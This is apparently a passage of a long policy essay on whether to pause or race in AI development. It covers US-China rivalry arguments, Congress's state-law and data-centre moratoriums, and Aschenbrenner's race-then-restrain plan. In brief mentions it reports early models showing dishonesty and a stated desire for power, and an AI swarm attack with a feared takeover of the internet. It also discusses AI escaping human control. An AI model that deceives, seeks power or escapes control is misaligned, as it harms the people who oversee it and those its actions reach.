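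OpenAI may since have reached such a point. In September 2026 it reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents did much of the troubleshooting. But people still set the priorities, and agents had needed human help on more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours, according to Fortune (2026). Altman's essay gives no test for deciding whether OpenAI should slow down in response to these figures.

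Amodei, who called for one that month, argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could have done little with the extra time. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

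Amodei's bacteria comparison is hard to reconcile with what his company, Anthropic, wrote at the time. In March 2023 it called safety research "urgently important" and described problems it had already found in its models, including dishonesty and a stated desire for power. His objection also covers only technical research. The signatories of the pause letter also wanted time to set up regulators, audits and liability rules, and governments could have begun that work without a stronger model to study. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

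Amodei's rule seems to be that developers should slow down once models are strong enough to learn from but before they can do catastrophic damage. The rule gives developers no way to recognise either point beforehand. Amodei changed his mind because AI progress had sped up since roughly the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face, neither of which he had named in 2023 as a signal to slow down. He also worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, the useful period for slowing down may be a year or less, and companies could spend much of it deciding whether it had begun.

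Anthropic made a serious attempt to settle the matter in advance with its first scaling policy, but it found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models came close to a threshold, and the available tests could not show whether they had crossed it. The February 2026 policy defines the threshold for automated research more precisely, as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Even then, the policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if its competitors are all careful and have stronger safeguards.

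## The argument that the United States must beat China

A company that fears careless rivals can ask for a law that binds them all, but American law does not bind developers in China. Opponents of AI rules therefore often argue that limits on American companies simply help Chinese ones. Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He wanted American companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could.

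People who say America must win disagree about what winning means. Some expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Others doubt that AGI is close and want most of the world to use American chips and models.

### From a Chinese plan to an American commission

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues. The New Yorker later reported that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

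In its early years the argument mostly served companies that wanted to avoid privacy and antitrust laws. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A photograph of his notes for a hearing that year showed the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills could weaken the United States against China, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. China was meanwhile enforcing antitrust law against its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

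The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, told Congress in its 2021 report that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. These measures all required more government action, but from 2023 Andreessen and others cited the same rivalry as a reason for the government to do less.

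### What the campaigns asked for

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, so the veto is only weak evidence that the China argument worked.

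Witnesses in Congress also brought up China, though some described it as a country with too many AI rules to imitate. In a hearing quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia AI, warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of AI rules have also made the opposite claim, that China is hard to compete against because it has so few.

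On the day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That claim is hard to reconcile with private investment, where American companies spend far more.

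On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $590 billion in market value in a day, a fall that *Why China Succeeds* (2026) attributes to doubts about American dominance. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung American AI companies". Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 is very unlikely to have been his reason.

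*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that other analysts concluded the United States should tighten its chip controls instead of speeding up. It adds that R1's performance was predictable from a simple extrapolation of past trends, and that people still dispute the reported training cost. R1 showed that a Chinese company was close behind, but not whether the United States should respond by loosening its own rules or by restricting China's access to chips.

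In March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The company asked for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and freedom to train models on copyrighted works. It argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such works and American ones could not. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every proposal. The year 2030 seems to come from China's 2017 plan, which set it as a target for industry leadership, and a country can reach such a target without anything irreversible happening that year.

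The plan, which the administration published in July 2025, opened with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but it gave no date by which anyone would win. Officials promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage states from regulating AI, and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected an attempt to ban state AI laws outright.

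In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. They wanted to elect candidates who shared "the pro-AI agenda" and defeat policies they thought would help China "gain global AI superiority".

### Two races with different deadlines

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out, and then criticises, four assumptions behind the case for a race: that AGI is feasible soon, that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its rivals do not, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on which country gains that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. Under this argument, the deadline *T* is the day on which the first country builds AGI, or an earlier day on which its lead becomes too large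 to close.

Several of Biden's senior officials accepted much of this. They told Axios that they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. He and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner each proposed ways for democracies to use a lead in AI.

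For Sacks, winning instead meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", with American chips, software and models in use almost everywhere. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In this adoption race, the United States would lose its chance to win once so many countries had built on Chinese technology that switching was no longer practical. That would happen country by country over many years, and customers who leave can come back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count such a contest as a race, because it has no defined end and the loser may catch up.

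The two views lead to opposite policies on chips. Suppose Nvidia could sell 100,000 advanced chips to a Chinese company. Someone who believes in the AGI race would want the government to block the sale, because the chips could be used to train the decisive model in China. Someone who believes in the adoption race would allow it, so that the company keeps using American software and buys less from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, since otherwise China would have more reason to make its own. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the military idea of winning to a race for nuclear weapons and the economic idea to a race for oil.

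American policy has moved from the first view towards the second, though not consistently. The Action Plan promised both to export American AI widely and to enforce chip controls more strictly. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the H200 decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

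Economists who study the controls suggest that each side may be right about a different period. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, but that Chinese companies adapted with models that need less computing power. The Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the chip industry over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 63% agreed and 4% disagreed. One of them, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, said her own research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down.

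If export controls delay China now but strengthen its chip industry later, the better policy depends on when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it by 2028 can accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for a US lead when AGI arrives. That reasoning is weaker for someone who expects AGI around 2050, because the delay would be temporary and the controls would probably create a lasting competitor.

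Doubting that AGI is imminent also weakens the case against safety rules. If no country is about to gain permanent dominance, a few months of testing might cost American companies some sales but would not put them permanently behind. Sacks and Krishnan could still object that the rules were wasteful, but it would be harder for them to argue that there is no time for testing.

### Is China racing to AGI?

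Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government mainly wants industries to adopt AI, partly to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

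Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to spend on it than American companies do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI would have to act in the physical world, and that training ever larger language models would not achieve this.

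Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes from evidence of this kind that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are the ones racing. He also calls the story dangerous because China might start racing if it came to believe that America already was. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, gives a small example. She was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there pointed out that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

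Ó hÉigeartaigh gives good evidence of what China's government has planned so far, but plans can change. If AGI looked close, Chinese leaders could reconsider within months, and they would already have capable companies to work with. A secret programme would also leave few traces in public documents, although very large data centres are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues note that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, though there are a few signs of caution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

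China's reasons for spending so little on AGI are also in some doubt. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese companies, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China may be staying out of the race partly because American controls make it too expensive to enter. Lifting the controls because China isn't racing could then remove one of its reasons for staying out.

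### The rivalry that does exist

The best argument that the rivalry is real is that China is competing to adopt AI, whether or not it wants AGI. A government that spreads AI through its factories, ports and power grids is competing in just the way Sacks described, so the AI+ Initiative is evidence of an adoption race, even though it is evidence against an AGI race. UTS (2025), an Australian university, reported that China accounted for more than 70% of the world's AI patent filings and that Huawei had built a serious alternative to American chips. Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry. Chinese companies also give away the trained parameters of many of their models, which are used abroad, including by some American technology companies, according to the Lowy Institute.

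Patent counts exaggerate China's strength, because a filing may be worth very little. The United States also still leads in the most cited research. But the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, according to a Stanford report that Abiri cites.

The military rivalry is also real. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI well short of AGI could still help an army find targets or break into networks. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

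None of this shows that dropping safety rules would help. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems and asks whether deregulation solves them. If rivals can close a gap in about a year, a few months' lead gained by skipping safety work will soon disappear, while the weaker safeguards may remain. The narrowing gap, which campaigners for speed cite as proof that America must hurry, is at least as good a reason to doubt that hurrying would produce a lasting lead.

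Many of the people making the China argument stand to gain from it. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in the chips, energy and data centres his essay recommended building. Companies also tend to believe in the version of the race that suits their business. Nvidia sells chips and calls export controls "misguided", whereas Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants the controls tightened.

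The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy. Such interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they aren't evidence of what China intends. The record of past estimates is a little more useful. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* finds evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

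### Why racing can look like the only choice

A government that is unsure of China's intentions may still decide to race, because racing seems better whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. The table shows the payoffs for one country, first as supporters of racing see them and then after two corrections. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

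| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | With shared risk | With a smaller prize too |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the supporters' view, if a country's rival holds back, the country gets an outcome worth 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

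Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first correction is that a race raises the risk of disasters that would hurt the winner too. Rivals in a hurry have less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A country that expects to lose might start a war to prevent it. Governments also need time to agree on rules and keep dangerous systems away from criminals, and better AI would not necessarily speed up that work. These dangers lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. That is still more than 0, so shared risk of this size makes the race worse without giving either country a reason to leave it.

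The second correction is to the value of winning. A lead of one generation may not be enough for a decisive advantage, and a large lead is hard to keep when a rival can steal models or sabotage data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

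That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. With the corrected numbers, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. The government would change its mind only if racing alone were worse than mutual restraint, or if a race between both countries were worse than losing. Either is plausible. Even a country racing alone could lose control of its AI, which would lower its payoff below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a race made extinction likely enough, a country would do better to stay out even when its rival was racing, but they do not take a position on that case.

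Their better objection is that the matrix treats the rival's choice as fixed, although each country is watching the other. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. On the supporters' own payoffs, the United States would do better on average by holding back if the chance of China racing even if the United States held back were below one in three. With the corrected payoffs, that threshold rises to two in three. These thresholds are only illustrative because they depend on the exact payoffs, but they show why it matters whether China is already racing. Inspections that could reveal a Chinese project early would also make holding back safer, because the United States could still respond before it lost.

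## Two moratoriums proposed in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that separate rules in fifty states would slow American companies and help China. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public. Supporters of each measure wanted it enacted immediately, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed neither.

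### Ten years without state AI laws

The version the House approved would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to PolitiFact. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported that this covered existing laws as well as new ones, including those on AI in hiring, housing and government benefits. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills at the time, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The House proposed no federal rules to replace the state laws it wanted to suspend.

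Republicans put the bar into President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation* describes it as a last-minute addition by the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows that the committee placed it in a section that also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise the government's computer systems. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits such a bill to provisions whose effect on the budget is more than incidental. A bar on state laws with no money attached would probably have failed that test.

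The committee published the text on 11 May and approved it three days later, along with the rest of its part of the bill. One of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation, but only on 21 May, a week after the committee approved the text and a day before the House passed the whole bill. The Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into 'big, beautiful bill' could be deleted* reported that the bill passed by a single vote. In June, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill, unless party leaders had found another vote for it.

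The hurry in the House had little to do with AI. Trump wanted to sign the tax bill by 4 July, and the moratorium was part of that bill, so it had to move as fast as the rest. Fortune (2025) quoted Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, as saying, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." That is a reason to pass one national law, but the House wanted to suspend the state laws without passing one. The argument about competing with China fits the measure better, since people who think any rule helps China will be content with no rules. The Daily Signal quoted a defender of the measure who said that China, unlike California, was not worrying about whether its AI "uses the right pronouns". Neither argument explains why the House couldn't wait for a proper hearing. If the race was going to last ten years, as the length of the moratorium implied, a few months of scrutiny would have done little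 harm.

Moreno himself doubted that the provision would survive the Senate's procedures. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* recounts that senators turned it into a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd Rule. Critics pointed out that California, with a budget of about $327 billion, could give up its $1.9 billion of broadband funds and keep its AI laws. Supporters said the provision would leave general laws on privacy and child safety in force, but Tennessee's attorney general thought its definitions were too broad for that.

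Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version, but she soon withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Not all 99 opposed the measure, since Cruz and others who had wanted it voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Still, governors, attorneys general and members of both parties had stopped it about seven weeks after its text became public.

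### Pre-emption after the vote

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress also treats as essential, but gave up within weeks. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which needed no vote. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

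Federal pressure may weaken state AI laws even without a federal statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public and drops many of the original's safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once.

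Congress has meanwhile become more careful. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. States could not add "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still protect minors and regulate the people who use AI. The bill would also set federal rules, unlike the 2025 bar, which would have suspended state laws without replacing them.

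Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, PYMNTS reported in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

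Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to even a three-year bar on state AI regulation because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Supporters of the 2025 bar treated the speed of AI as a reason to stop the states from regulating it, but it is also a reason to let them respond. A bar enacted in July 2025 would have lasted until 2035, almost three years after the date when Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system. Fiefia and Butler both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

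### A halt to data centres

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including sites already under construction. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or a very high power supply to each server rack.

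The bill would not fully pause AI development, because companies could still train models in the data centres they already have. It does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so companies probably couldn't install newer chips in them. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms, so AI would still advance, though more slowly.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met its conditions and one of those laws expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and give the public a share of the companies' wealth. They would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that the centres create union jobs and have the approval of nearby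 communities.

Taken literally, these conditions may be impossible to meet, since nobody knows how to ensure that AI displaces no workers. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could pass a law ending the moratorium even if the conditions had not been met.

The bill gives different reasons in different places. It opens with ten warnings, mostly from business leaders. Six are about jobs, one is about surveillance, one is about electricity, and one is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A second list, of earlier calls to regulate or slow AI, is mainly about the danger of AI itself and includes the 2023 pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement. Energy and local costs hardly appear in either list, yet most of the bill's conditions on new data centres concern them.

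In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". As in the 2023 letter, the argument compares two speeds and sets no deadline. The bill's warnings include timeframes only in predictions about work, which range from most white-collar jobs being automated in 12 to 18 months to half of them being automated in a decade.

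The campaign put less emphasis on the danger to humanity as it went on. In March, Sanders's office wanted to keep companies from releasing products that threaten "the future of humanity". Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. The corresponding passage in her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), referred instead to "long-term economic and social stability". The announcement also dropped the March warning about "an AI that destroys the planet", although Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm".

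At a November press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the electricity grid, and dirty air and water, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026). After the elections, Sanders was still warning that technology companies were putting humanity's future at risk, according to *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, a UA.News article citing the Guardian.

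On the day Sanders introduced the bill, an Associated Press report carried by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. By the end of August, neither version had got past referral to committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee prepared to vote on other data-centre bills in July, but that a moratorium was "not on the table".

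The bill's prospects have improved a little since then. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on that committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June. A month later he threatened one if Congress did not set guardrails, as Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*. He may now become the committee's chairman. But the bill lapses when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

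They also disagree among themselves. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a "mega" bill that would allow construction to continue but make data centres pay for the power and grid equipment they need, disclose their water use and stop making secret agreements with officials, according to Saxena (2026) in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

### Leicht's case against a pause

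Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, responded to the bill within about a week. In *Press Play To Continue*, he argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He thinks AI is developing under unusually good conditions, because a shortage of computing power keeps progress gradual, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a halt ruined investors, the industry that eventually replaced this one might develop under an autocracy. His argument therefore also appeals to urgency, since he fears losing conditions that may not return.

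Leicht mainly objects to the kind of pause that Congress would actually pass. Campaigners who fear catastrophe would need allies who care more about jobs, electricity bills or the power of technology companies, and far more voters share those concerns. Congress might then keep the popular halt to construction and drop the export ban. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, but an international treaty would take much longer. A halt in the United States alone would send chips, money and researchers abroad, so Leicht considers a partial pause worse than no pause.

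To keep AI development from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass before lifting the halt. Hardly any country would qualify at first, so the ban would cover nearly the whole world. Sanders's office says this would stop a global race. Leicht replies that supply chains would move over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already have. China also makes its own chips. The ban would probably slow other countries for a while. The case for the moratorium depends heavily on how long, but neither Leicht nor the sponsors give an estimate.

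Leicht also expects the bill to damage the politics of AI safety. Ideas that unite the populist left and right seldom get 60 votes in the Senate, and he predicts that moderates will condemn the moratorium to show that their own proposals are reasonable. Supporters reply that voters are on their side. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites more than 500 organisations that want a national halt, and a Quinnipiac poll in which even 55% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. After the midterms, Edwards (2026) reported in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that the lawmakers most eager to speed up data-centre construction were the most likely to have lost their seats.

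These results make it hard to call opposition to data centres a fringe cause. But voters who don't want one nearby may be happy for it to be built elsewhere, and the Common Dreams article criticises most national Democrats for not backing the moratorium. Leicht expected moderates to adopt the campaign's arguments about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk. Landsman's plan does leave out catastrophic risk, but it is mostly about costs and local effects rather than jobs. Trahan's rewritten bill is a partial exception because it would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, although nothing shows that the moratorium campaign led her to add this.

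Leicht would rather start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent audits, and decide on stricter measures once the audits show what is wrong. He thinks this could be in place within months to years.

### How the two measures compare

| | Bar on state AI laws | Data-centre moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Part of a tax and spending bill | Stand-alone bill |
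| Committee scrutiny | Approval three days after publication, with a related hearing a week later | Referral to committees, with no further action by the end of August 2026 |
| Votes | Passed the House inside the larger bill; removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 | None |
| Duration | Ten years | No end date |
| How it would end | By itself, or earlier through a new law | Only through a new law |
| Who would have to stop | States and local governments enforcing AI laws | Companies building or upgrading AI data centres, and exporters of AI hardware |

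Republicans attached the state-law bar to a bill they were determined to pass, whereas the data-centre moratorium was a stand-alone bill with little chance of passing. This difference seriously limits the comparison. The moratorium's supporters were in no position to rush it, so its slow progress doesn't show that they would have been patient if they had held a majority. Leicht expects that they would not have been. People who want faster AI are also not the only ones who attach measures to essential bills. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to add tighter controls on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

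Most of the public argument over data centres has taken place outside Congress. By March 2026 more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that in November voters in 13 states decided at least 50 local ballot measures, nearly always in favour of tighter limits. Voters were deciding about sites near their homes, so the results are weak evidence about whether the country should slow AI. Until Congress lifted it, a national moratorium would also block data centres in towns that want them. Landsman described local governments as "desperate for revenue" after state and federal cuts.

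The two measures would give AI companies opposite incentives on federal legislation. If the state-law bar had passed, the companies would have had little reason to want a federal law, because without one they would have operated for ten years with few rules made specifically for AI. The data-centre moratorium would give them a very strong reason to want one, because the halt would continue if Congress did nothing. That pressure could help Congress reach an agreement, but it could also push members into passing a weak law quickly to restart construction.

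Congress could repeal either measure with an ordinary statute, although 41 senators could block the repeal. The practical effects would be harder to reverse. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program in 2027 would gain little from a state law that came back into force in 2035. A company could restart work on a half-built data centre, but it might not win back the investors and engineers who had gone abroad.

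## Plans to race first and restrain later

A government that fears both losing to China and losing control of AI could hurry now in order to slow down later. Several plans from 2024 and 2025 take this form. Their authors agree with pause campaigners that advanced AI could escape human control, and with many accelerationists that America could lose its lead for good. They want the United States and its allies to get well ahead and then use part of the lead to make AI safe or to reach a settlement with China. For this to work:

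1. The United States and its allies must gain a lead, know roughly how large it is, and keep it until superintelligence is close.
2. China must neither catch up by hurrying nor attack.
3. The leader must actually slow down.
4. The time gained must be enough to make the systems safe.
5. China, seeing that it can't win, must accept a settlement.

### Aschenbrenner's plan

The best-known version is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript by Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked on aligning superintelligence at OpenAI. Lawfare reported that he thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, AGI would then do AI research itself, leading to vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Aschenbrenner did not believe a start-up could handle such systems, and he expected the American government to have some kind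 of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

His reason for hurrying is military. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he points to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive. He thinks such a lead might also let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

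Aschenbrenner thought China could still win. Its AI chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In ten years China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, and it could steal the algorithms it lacked. He wanted American laboratories to tighten their security before key discoveries leaked "in the next 12-24 months". That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the laboratories acted in time, because a successful theft could stay secret for years.

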